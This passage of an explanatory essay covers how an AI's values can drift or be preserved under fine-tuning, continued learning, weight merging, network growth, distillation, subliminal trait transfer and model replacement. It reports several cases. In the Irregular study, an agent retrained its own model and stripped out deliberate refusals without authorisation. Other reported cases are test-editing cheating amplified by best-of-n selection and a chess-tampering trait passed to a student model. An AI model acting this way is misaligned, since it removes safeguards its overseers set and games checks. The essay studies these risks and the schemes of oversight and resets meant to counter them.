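Kaczér and colleagues ran into this difficulty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad legal advice with various safeguards and counted its misaligned answers to general questions. They also used the safeguards while teaching the model a harmless but unfamiliar task, algebra in which the four arithmetic symbols had changed meanings. They added their KL penalty to ordinary supervised training, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly, but the trade-off is similar.

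| Safeguard | Misaligned answers after bad legal advice | Correct answers in the altered algebra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 0% |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 26.8% | 29.4% |
| 5% extra data, random chat examples | 2.3% | 28.5% |
| 5% extra data, selected chat examples | 0.8% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment, but it also prevented any learning of the new algebra. It did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, so the altered algebra may be an unusually hard case. Each result comes from a single run.

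The last row did best on both counts, but its safeguard required someone to judge the model's values. Kaczér and colleagues had to decide which models counted as misaligned, deliberately make several of them, and then pick chat examples to which those models assigned much lower probability than a well-behaved model did. Another of their methods needs the same sort of judgement. It pushes activations towards an "evil" direction during training so that the weights don't have to move that way. This cut misalignment by almost 97% on average, but it stopped a smaller model from improving at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The methods that required no judgement about values either were less targeted or, like the random examples, made more of the answers incoherent.

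### Why the penalty covers only what training shows it

The solution above is for one context. In practice, the training program computes the penalty on the contexts in the training data, *D*, and averages the results:

penalty = β × average over *c* in *D* of KL(π(· | *c*) ‖ π₀(· | *c*)).

This expression includes only contexts in *D*. Training can still change the network's behavior in other contexts, because all contexts share the same weights instead of each having its own table of probabilities. For example, when a developer trains a mathematics tutor with a KL penalty, the penalty measures how much the way it talks about mathematics has changed, but what it would tell a suicidal student can change without affecting the penalty.

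The penalty can still help indirectly, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model that barely moves on the training data often barely moves elsewhere. Researchers at Cognizant describe an exception. They used evolution strategies, a method that tries many random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that score best. The resulting models stayed close to the original on the new task, much closer than models trained with GRPO, but drifted further than the GRPO models on old tasks. The random changes had pushed the weights in directions that didn't affect the new task, so the drift wasn't visible there.

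Cognizant's remedy was to pull every weight slightly back towards its original value after each step. The average loss of accuracy on old tasks fell from about 5 percentage points to nearly zero, and performance on the new task held up. This method doesn't depend on the choice of examples, but similarity in weights is only a rough proxy for similarity in behaviour. Even with the pull, these weights ended up further from the original than GRPO's did. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) mentions an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited just 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Since such a small edit can change a skill that much, a small edit might also change a value substantially.

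A developer could also compute the KL penalty on a wide range of extra contexts, including ones with suicidal students. The developer wouldn't need to write ideal answers for them, because the penalty compares the new model's outputs with the original model's. But someone would have to think of the important contexts, or gather so many that the important ones are probably included.

### Learning after release

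So far, developers have fine-tuned a model, tested it, and released weights that then stay the same. With continued learning, the weights would keep changing while people use the system.

Developers of the major chatbots don't yet let them keep learning from use. As Transformer explains, telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on its weights. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Another is that users would be doing the training. Transformer points out that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that well-meaning ones could probably make it forget its original training just by using it enough. Some researchers at Anthropic expected a satisfying solution in 2026. A column in Mint that year still described released models as static, and guessed that safety concerns were probably holding companies back.

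Research systems have gone further. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen main one, and the memory network updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens. The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a system that checks an agent's failures for lessons. MetaClaw immediately adds some of these lessons to the agent's instructions as rules, and it trains a LoRA add-on when the user's calendar shows that they are busy. Its developers tested it on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, but they measured accuracy, so the test doesn't show what a month of such training would do to the agent's values.

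In the November 2026 preprint behind The Rio Times headline, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself, without any training. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew five of its edits in the main series of eight sessions. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the changes never accumulated. The preprint recommends that a person approve every model made this way. Nobody has independently replicated the result.

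According to the Mint column, if a model kept learning after release, safety tests done beforehand would describe it only as it was on the day of the test. The column gives the example of a law firm whose model learns from every opinion its lawyers write and every correction a partner makes. The model could become superb at finding loopholes, including for criminals, and might gradually lose its guardrails as it learned.

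### Why copies that keep learning drift apart

Suppose the law firm's model started as an exact copy of one in a hospital. After a year, each set of weights is the original plus the sum of its own updates:

*w*_A = *w*₀ + updates from the law firm, *w*_B = *w*₀ + updates from the hospital.

Part of the difference is systematic, because a copy learns different things from contracts than from X-rays. But the copies would separate even if they did the same kind of work, because each would see different cases in a different order. If these accidental differences change each copy randomly at every step, with average squared length σ², then the average squared distance between the copies after *n* steps is 2*n*σ², which grows as long as they keep learning.

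An anchor like Cognizant's limits the random part of the change. If each step also pulls the weights 1% of the way back to the original, each copy's squared distance from the original levels off at about 50σ². Without the pull, it would reach 10,000σ² after 10,000 steps. But the anchor also gradually undoes anything useful the copy has learned, unless new training keeps reinforcing it.

Exchanging memories reveals when context has made two copies differ, but it won't remove the differences between these two. The lawyers' copy would read the hospital's notes and still respond with its own weights. Restoring the original weights would remove the differences, but it would also erase a year of learning from both copies.

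### Averaging the copies

An alternative is to average the two sets of weights and give the result to both the firm and the hospital. The two copies would then be identical again and might keep some of what each had learned, but they would not necessarily keep the original values.

Two networks can behave identically but have different weights, and averaging those weights can produce a network that behaves like neither. For example, a toy network could multiply its input by one weight, *u*, and then by another, *v*. If one copy has *u* = *v* = 1 and another has *u* = *v* = −1, both return every input unchanged, since (−1) × (−1) = 1. Their average has *u* = *v* = 0 and returns zero for every input.

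Copies that started from the same weights are less likely to have this problem, at least while their weights remain close. For small changes, a network's behaviour responds almost linearly to its weights, so averaging the weights of two copies produces a model that behaves roughly like the average of the two. If one copy has 9 to 1 odds in favour of refusing a certain request and the other has 9 to 1 odds against, the merged model might refuse about half the time. Merging makes the copies agree by giving both a disposition that neither had before, and that the original may not have had either.

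Averaging is more useful against random drift. If 100 copies have each drifted independently, the squared distance from the original to their mean is, on average, a hundredth of the squared distance to a typical copy. But averaging doesn't reduce drift that the copies share. If all 100 learn from users who like flattery, each becomes more flattering, and so does their average. A majority vote among copies with a common flaw has the same weakness. Averaging also preserves shared learning along with shared drift, so anyone who wants to keep one and remove the other has to decide which is which.

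### An agent that retrained its own model

These risks can arise even if a developer doesn't plan to use continued learning. In September 2026 the AI security lab Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes an agent that changed its own model during routine maintenance. The agent maintained an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language invented for the experiment. The application and the agent both ran on the same open-weight model, which TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies as Alibaba's Qwen.

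The application began with a score of 0% on a set of test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the system handled their queries. The instructions didn't mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could put a new model into service. It concluded that the model was the problem, fine-tuned it and installed the new version. Every future instance of the agent also ran on the new weights.

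Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the tools and the weights, and less likely when the application itself had a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about a set of fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, and the refusals stopped in every service that used the model and in the agent itself.

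The complaint had pointed towards fewer refusals, so this differs from the insecure-code case, in which unrelated training spilled over into values. The agent treated the model as a faulty component, and may never have considered that the same model was running the agent. This doesn't suggest that it wanted different values. The modification removed a restriction that someone had put there on purpose, and nobody had authorised its removal. Irregular recommends that operators decide in advance whether an agent may modify a model, and require separate approval before a modified model goes into use.

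## Making the network larger or training a replacement

Besides fine-tuning an AI, a developer can make it more capable by using its existing weights more effectively, adding units to the network, or training a new network from scratch. In general, the more of the old network a method discards, the more the developer has to know about the old AI's values to preserve them.

### Getting more from the same weights

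Faster chips let a network do more work in a day without changing its weights. Salib considers this a relatively low-risk way for an AI to improve itself, although it might involve building a semiconductor factory, which would make the improvement easier to notice. Thinking about brain emulations makes him doubt whether priorities would survive a large speed-up. A very fast emulation would face different opportunity costs from the person it came from, and would find the slow physical world awkward to deal with. At a thousand times normal speed, waiting ten minutes for someone's approval would feel like waiting a week, and an emulation of someone who used to ask permission might stop asking.

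The comparison is weaker for a language model. An instance does no computation when it has nothing to read, so waiting has no effect on it. But an agent that keeps working while it waits could produce a week's worth of text between human replies. All that text would enter its context and could change what the agent favours.

A developer can also run many instances on the same problem and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, at least one of 30 attempts will succeed 96% of the time. This only helps if there is a way to identify a good answer, and the choice of checker affects how the whole system behaves. Suppose that in 1% of attempts the model cheats by editing the tests its program has to pass, and that these attempts always get the highest score. A system that keeps the best of 100 attempts would then cheat 63% of the time.

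Longer reasoning also works through the context, because the model's own conclusions become part of what it reads next. This helps it catch mistakes, but could also lead it to reject a rule it would have followed if it had answered immediately. The model may then have different priorities after ten minutes of reasoning than after ten seconds, even though its weights are the same.

### Adding units without changing the output

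It is possible to enlarge a network without changing what it does. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced this method at Google to save training time. They wanted new weights *w*′ for a larger network *g* that satisfied

*g*(*x*; *w*′) = *f*(*x*; *w*) for every input *x*,

where *f* is the smaller network and *w* its weights. Researchers call this function-preserving growth.

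A network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. Suppose a unit outputs *h* and has an outgoing weight of 0.8, so it contributes 0.8*h* to the next layer. An engineer adds a second unit with the same incoming weights, which therefore also outputs *h*, and gives each twin an outgoing weight of 0.4. Together they contribute

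0.4*h* + 0.4*h* = 0.8*h*,

as before. This is true whatever *h* is, so it holds for every input, including ones nobody has thought of. The engineer doesn't need to know what the unit does. Like an exact copy, the larger network keeps all the original's values, and any backdoors too. Its file won't match the original's hash, though, and because the computer now does its additions differently, rounding may occasionally tip a close choice between two tokens.

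Chen and colleagues could also make a network deeper by inserting a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. This works for units that replace negative totals with zero, because doing that twice has the same effect as doing it once. The method fails for some other common kinds of unit.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, were harder to enlarge without changing their function. They repeatedly rescale each layer's numbers using the average and spread of those numbers, so adding units can change how the old units' numbers are rescaled. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) showed that most existing methods didn't strictly preserve a transformer's function, either because of this rescaling or because of how they added layers. An earlier method, from *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models* (2022), did preserve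 it, but only for one variety of transformer and only when doubling the width.

*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) removed most of these restrictions. Its method can, for example, widen a layer from 512 numbers to 768 by padding it with the average of its existing numbers and adjusting the rescaling to compensate. A new layer can start with outgoing weights of zero, so it adds nothing to the running total that passes through the network. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (2023) proves that some of the other new weights can then take any values.

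Developers mostly grow networks to save computation. *LEMON* reports savings of 57% for an image model and 33% for a language model, compared with training the larger network from scratch. Saving computation doesn't require preserving the original network's function exactly. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) notes that stacking copies of a network's layers changes its function but works well in practice. A developer who cares only about performance may therefore use a method that disturbs the old values from the start.

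### Why the guarantee ends when training resumes

A newly enlarged network is no more capable than before, because it gives the same outputs. The developer has to train it to benefit from the extra units. At first, training can't separate the twin units. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so twins with equal weights receive equal updates and keep behaving like one unit.

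Chen and colleagues separated the twins by adding a little random noise to one, which made the match with the original only approximate. *LEMON* divides the outgoing weight unequally instead. Outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.3 still add to 0.8, so the output is the same, but the gradients for the twins' incoming weights are in the ratio 5 to 3.

Suppose the network is just this pair of twins, each with an incoming weight of 1. An input of 2 produces an output of 1.6, but the target in the training example is 2. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, one gradient step has the following effect.

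| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 1 and 1 | 1.04 and 1.024 |
| Outgoing weights | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.58 and 0.38 |
| Output for an input of 2 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The twins now differ and the error is almost gone. But the output for an input of 1 has also changed, although no training example included that input. From here on, training can damage the network's values just as any other fine-tuning can. Chen and colleagues point out that after function-preserving growth, every change is an improvement as long as each training step is one. But an improvement here means a lower loss, and a network's loss can fall while its values get worse.

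Some methods freeze the original weights and train only the new ones. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) does this with a model of a billion weights, adding about 60% as many new ones. *SCALE* (2025) also keeps the connections from new units to old ones at zero, so the original part of each layer computes the same thing throughout training. When the researchers let these connections train, the model gradually forgot some of the English it had learned. It forgot considerably more with a method that adds layers in the middle of the network.

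Enlarging a network can change its behaviour even if the old computation stays the same, because the new units must affect the output to add any skill. Suppose the original part of a network gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of refusing a request. If the new units contribute odds of 20 to 1 in favour of complying, the whole network will comply about three times out of four. As with a LoRA add-on, deleting the new units would restore the original network but remove the new skill.

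### Training a successor for the same reward

A developer who trains a new network from scratch can reuse the old training objective, but the new network may still learn different values. In Salib's example, a paper-clip maker valued bending metal and its successor valued casting it. Suppose a factory can make 100 clips an hour by bending or 300 by casting. Under the reward formula, casting scores 300 and bending 100, while under the first AI's learned goal, casting scores 0 and bending 100. Judged by that learned goal, the successor fails because it found a better way to earn the reward.

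This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations. Salib considers whether two AIs could avoid the problem by sharing a single running copy of the reward function, so that any reward one received would count for both. That would stop them competing for reward, but it wouldn't help an AI that cares about bending metal rather than its reward.

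Salib gives several reasons to expect goal misgeneralisation in capable AIs. Many goals correlate with reward during training, so an AI that happens to pursue one of them early on is rewarded for it and may keep developing that goal. Abstract goals are also hard to plan around. A person can easily plan a morning around getting food, but would struggle to plan one around having the most descendants. Developers also discard AIs that obviously game their reward, which removes some of the AIs that pursue reward directly.

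Salib's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to value things like food and sex, and they didn't change their priorities when Darwin explained where those values came from. Salib asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

These arguments make it plausible that an AI's goals will differ from its reward, but they don't establish how much two AIs trained on the same reward will differ from each other. If nearly every network trained to make paper clips ended up loving to bend metal, a developer could reproduce that love by repeating the training, without knowing about it. Researchers can measure how reliably training produces the same result.

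### The same recipe with a different random seed

Training involves random choices, which can include the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so developers can repeat the same training procedure with a different seed and compare the results.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the text predictions of models trained with different seeds. After an early period of agreement, the predictions diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions were most similar for common words and grammatical words such as "the", and less similar for rarer words and words that carry more of a sentence's content. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found "an astonishing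 degree of universality" in the large-scale internal structure of four models trained with different seeds, though one feature developed differently in two of them.

This suggests that large networks trained on the same text end up broadly alike. But specific tendencies can vary a lot, even when the same trained network is fine-tuned twice with only the random seed changed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some human-like reasoning biases were almost absent with one seed and much stronger with another. Scores on a test of knowledge varied slightly less. Averaging over several seeds gave more stable estimates of the biases, but a developer who replaces a model gets a single network, whose biases may differ from the average.

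Safety can vary too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports fine-tuning several models five times each on the same data. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Every run made the model more harmful, so the direction of the change was more predictable than its size.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that trained a model of 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. The random seed affected accuracy more than any change the researchers made to the data or the training recipe. All three versions always reasoned in Greek and at similar length, but the share of replies that left out the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

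A plausible explanation is that training reliably reproduces what its examples show repeatedly and leaves the rest partly to chance. If so, a successor will probably share the values that its training data repeatedly show, but it may not share a by-product of the original's training, such as a love of bending metal. A real successor usually also differs in size, data and training recipe, so these experiments probably understate how different it would be.

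### Teaching a new network to imitate the old one

Instead of hoping that the same recipe leads to the same values, a developer can train the new network to imitate the original's outputs. This is called distillation, and researchers call the original the teacher and the new network the student. The developer collects a set of contexts *D*, records the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens, and trains the student to minimise

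average over *c* in *D* of KL(P(· | *w*, *c*) ‖ P(· | *w*ₛ, *c*)),

where *w*ₛ are the student's weights. Some methods record only the text the teacher writes, which contains less information. If a teacher would approve a risky plan 70% of the time and reject it 30% of the time, one written answer conceals its doubts.

The formula uses the same divergence as the KL penalty in fine-tuning and, like that penalty, covers only the contexts in *D*. But a fine-tuned network starts out matching the original everywhere, while a new student can't be expected to match it outside *D*.

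Imitation is imperfect even in simple cases. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into new networks with the same design, so the students were capable of matching their teachers. With a small network that read handwritten digits, and enough examples, student and teacher agreed on more than 99% of test images. With a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement was far lower, even after they added many artificial images to the training set.

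Even these agreement figures can overstate how much the student learned from the teacher. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images, even if neither has learned anything from the other. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one trained on an unrelated teacher. They concluded that a major cause of the mismatch was the training procedure, which failed to find weights that matched the teacher even on the training examples.

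More recent work has confirmed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, even when the two had the same design. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025), distillation brought language models' reasoning closer to their teachers' than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the students that imitated their teachers most closely didn't reliably perform best. A developer therefore can't conclude from a student's good test scores that it has become like its teacher.

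The same applies to behaviour that ordinary performance tests don't measure. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites research in which distillation changed models' social biases without affecting standard scores. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with ordinary instruction-trained models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20% compared with 18%). They also endorsed stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% compared with 4.9%), but leaked private information less often (50% compared with 97% in one test). The study didn't compare the distilled models with their teachers, so it's unclear from these figures which changes came from imitating them.

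The student is often an existing model that has already had safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling harmless tasks into such a model can weaken its refusals, and that the choice of prompt template can make this worse. The student may then lose its own caution without learning the teacher's.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

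Distillation can also transfer more than the developer intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy became more likely to name that animal when asked for its favourite.

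Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting point, and a short calculation gives the idea. Let the student start with weights *w*₀, and the teacher have weights *w*₀ + *d*, where *d* is the small change that made it love owls. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

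*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore tends to push the student in the direction that made the teacher love owls. In an unrelated network, *d* would be a meaningless list of changes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation in terms of activations, in which the effect depends partly on directions specific to each model.

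A shared starting point helps but is not essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with families of small models whose histories were known. It counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group, whose teachers had no such preference.

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
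|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the animal. The first four rows cover Pythia models with 160 million weights, and the last covers transfer between Pythia and OLMo, another model family. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, teachers from the same model had no consistent advantage. This may be partly because the probabilities contain more obvious clues. Removing animal names from them greatly reduced the transfer.

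*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. In its experiments, the effect appeared only when the fine-tuning used a small add-on of the right size, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the instructions. A Qwen model whose teacher loved wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as during training, but in only 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues did get the effect by training all the weights of a small model, so the add-on isn't necessary. But the sensitivity to instructions suggests that students often learn something narrower than the teacher's preference.

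The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. Another teacher always tried to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its student cheated in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Skill also transferred to a student that learned from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.

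In all these subliminal learning experiments, the student acquired the trait more weakly than the teacher had it, and often acquired something slightly different. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits transfer in clusters, so a student whose teacher loves one colour can end up favouring a similar colour over the teacher's favourite. Learning to love turquoise instead of blue is harmless, but learning loyalty to the developer's chief executive instead of the developer would be a serious problem. A developer who hoped to transfer values without understanding them would still have to know what to look for to notice the difference, and removing suspicious examples from the data might not prevent it.

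### When the successor can do more than the original

Even perfect imitation would not be enough if the successor is supposed to be more capable, because, as Stanton and colleagues point out, a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it. The developer wants the successor to change the answers that reflect the original's lack of skill but keep those that reflect its values.

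Weak-to-strong training shows how this can work when questions have correct answers. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes, and test whether the strong model does better than its teacher. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one would get 90% after training on correct answers. If it gets 80% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered two thirds of the gap. OpenAI researchers did this in 2023 with GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the teacher. They added a term to the loss that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, and on language tasks it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5.

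GPT-4 presumably did better than its teacher because it had already learned a lot about language, so the weak answers served more to identify the task than to show how to do it. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell that GPT-4's departures from the weak answers were mostly improvements. With values, the only answers available are the original's own, and a departure from them might be either a correction or a change of values.

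Suppose an AI approves a loan contract because it can't follow clause 40. Its successor understands that the clause will ruin the borrower, and refuses. If the original would also have refused had it understood the clause, the successor has kept its values. Imitating the approval would only have reproduced the original's failure to understand. A developer could check by explaining clause 40 to the original in simpler terms, although a slanted explanation could sway its answer. If the successor proposes something the original couldn't understand even with help, the original has no informed answer to imitate. The developer then has to judge what the original's values would imply in that case, which requires knowing something about those values.

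### Keeping an agent's files and replacing its model

Companies often replace the model an agent runs on while keeping the files that describe the agent and record its past. They may do this because a better or cheaper model has come out or the old one is no longer available. Users see the same name and memories, even though all the weights have changed.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an agent's behaviour. They wrote a description of an assistant that treated rules as "non-negotiable", and memories of three times it had resisted pressure to cut corners. They gave these files to three open-weight models, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and tested them on workplace dilemmas from 12 regulated fields. They first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure,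 then had it choose what to do in a particular case, and finally challenged its choice in a follow-up message.

In all 5,760 runs, another language model rated the agent's initial commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. The agents' behavior after the challenge varied more.

| Model | Followed the rules with the files | Effect of the files |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.1% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | +1.2 points |
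| GLM | 93.8% | −0.2 points |

Switching between Gemma and either of the other models changed compliance by more than chance would explain, though only just in DeepSeek's case. Kang and colleagues didn't adjust for making several comparisons, so the DeepSeek result is fairly weak. Switching between GLM and DeepSeek made no significant difference. The files describing the character clearly improved Gemma's compliance but had little or no effect on the other two models. Without the files, Gemma would have complied less often than GLM did with them.

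These differences are small, and they come from multiple-choice questions about one kind of behaviour. GLM broke the rules in about 6% of cases and DeepSeek in about 5%, but these may have been different cases, so the models' behaviour could differ more than the totals do. The researchers also used general files they had written themselves, whereas a real agent's notes might suit the model that wrote them. Kang and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which memories in a fixed format reliably survived a change of model, while accuracy with condensed notes in ordinary language changed by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the switch.

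Kang and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, a note telling the agent that its underlying system had recently changed but its identity and values had not, and that it should return to its written principles if it noticed itself drifting. The note made no significant difference to how often any of the three models followed the rules.

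## Comparing a changed system with its original

Someone who changes an AI usually still has the old weights, which cost little to store and can be run again years later by anyone with the right software. A frozen original, a stored copy that nobody alters, can be used to restore the old system after a mistake, and it can also answer questions. Suppose a hospital upgrades the AI that decides who may see patients' records. The hospital can give both versions the same requests and compare their answers. It can also show the old version what the new one did and ask whether it objects. Nobody has to write down the AI's values for this, because the original applies them when it answers.

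### What agreement in tests can establish

Suppose the two versions give the same answer to all of *n* independent requests. If they really disagree about a proportion *d* of requests, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *d* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *d* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tests without a disagreement | 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate | Deviations this allows in a billion decisions |
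|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

These bounds hold only if the tests are independent samples of real use. If the testers write 30 requests and reword each one a hundred times, they may learn little more than they would from 30 tests, and the bound would be close to 10%. If engineers write the test requests in tidy English but the nurses who use the system type in abbreviations, the bound doesn't cover the nurses' requests.

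Random samples also miss rare situations. If one request in 100,000 gives the AI a chance to turn off its own monitoring, a random sample of 3,000 requests probably contains none. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore suggests simulating many more high-stakes situations than low-stakes ones. If testers write 3,000 varied cases in which the AI could turn off its monitoring and find no disagreement, the 0.1% bound applies to those cases. A billion decisions would include about 10,000 of them, so around ten could still go wrong.

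Comparing the two systems is harder in practice because even the original can answer the same request differently from one run to the next. If it approves a request 90% of the time, two runs will differ 18% of the time. Testers therefore have to compare rates, which takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI's rate of leaking records has risen from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 runs of each version.

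A disagreement may also be the improvement the hospital paid for. Testers can reduce this problem by using only requests where the original gives the same answer after a fuller explanation, but that excludes the hard cases, which are probably why the hospital wanted an upgrade.

### Resetting systems before they drift

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could use stored originals to keep its AI systems aligned with its goals for a very long time. One precaution is to reset each working system often to a thoroughly tested state, by clearing its context and memory and restoring any weights that have changed. The system then has less time to drift from those goals, and testers only need to check how it behaves over short periods of use.

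Resetting a system also erases what it has learned. If an agent needs 20 days to learn to use a hospital's records, and the operators reset it every 30 days, it works at full skill only a third of the time. For research and engineering, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests looking for the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the skill it needs, and testing the result. The institution could then reset systems to this trained version so they wouldn't have to relearn everything, but any flaw the testers missed would return with every reset.

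Frequent resets and some kinds of testing may also be unethical. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that they would be seriously wrong if done to human minds, and that AI systems might also matter morally. Its example is learning a person's motives by running thousands of digital copies of them, some under great stress or on drugs. It suggests that designers might be able to build AI systems that such treatment doesn't harm, but it doesn't settle the question. Resetting an AI to protect its values also overrides one of those values if the AI wants to keep its memories.

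### Asking fresh copies to judge

Some work takes months, so operators can't keep restarting it. For such work, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that copies with less experience supervise those with more. An AI doing research might think about a problem for a long time, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved or rejected each new design. The supervisors would only have to recognise a catastrophe, not appreciate everything good about a design. They would still need computing time, and they would probably reject some good ideas because they didn't understand them.

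Suppose a hospital's AI has been working for a year and now lets researchers use patients' records without consent during an outbreak. When it was new, it refused all such requests. The hospital can start fresh copies of the original, tell them about the outbreak and ask what they would do. These copies haven't had a year to drift, but their answers depend on what the hospital tells them, which will always be incomplete.

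*AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving several copies different summaries, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. The copies can then compare their verdicts and advise on how to brief further copies. The hospital might tell ten copies about the outbreak first and ten about the patients' objections first. If nearly all 20 approve, the original would probably have changed its policy too, given the same information. If nearly all refuse, the working copy has probably drifted, unless it knows something important that the briefings omitted. If the first ten approve and the others refuse, the original has no settled view on the question, so neither policy departs from its view.

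Consulting 20 copies about every request would take a lot of computation. For a complex goal, *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favors having a central group of interpreters, similar to a court, and training working systems to do what the interpreters would want. Testers then have the simpler job of checking whether a system correctly predicts the interpreters' verdicts and is motivated to follow them. They can check the predictions against the interpreters' actual answers. A system that follows the interpreters also has a reason to ask them when it is unsure. However, one bad interpretation would affect every system, so there should be several interpreters, who settle their differences before anyone relies on the result.

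A judge might also be lenient towards its own kind. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The results for the latter two are reassuring about this simple bias, but an original and its successor may also share assumptions that neither notices, and the original would then approve of a mistake even without favouritism.

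### Telling drift from better information

The hospital's AI may have changed its policy because it learned how the outbreak was spreading, or because a year of requests from researchers made it care less about patients. Exchanging memories between copies can show that the change came from what one of them has read, but not whether the reading taught it something or corrupted it. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three reasons to suspect drift.

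The clearest sign that a system's values have changed is that its new wishes contradict a plain statement of its old values. This is convincing where such a statement exists, but there may not be one for an AI that can't state its values.

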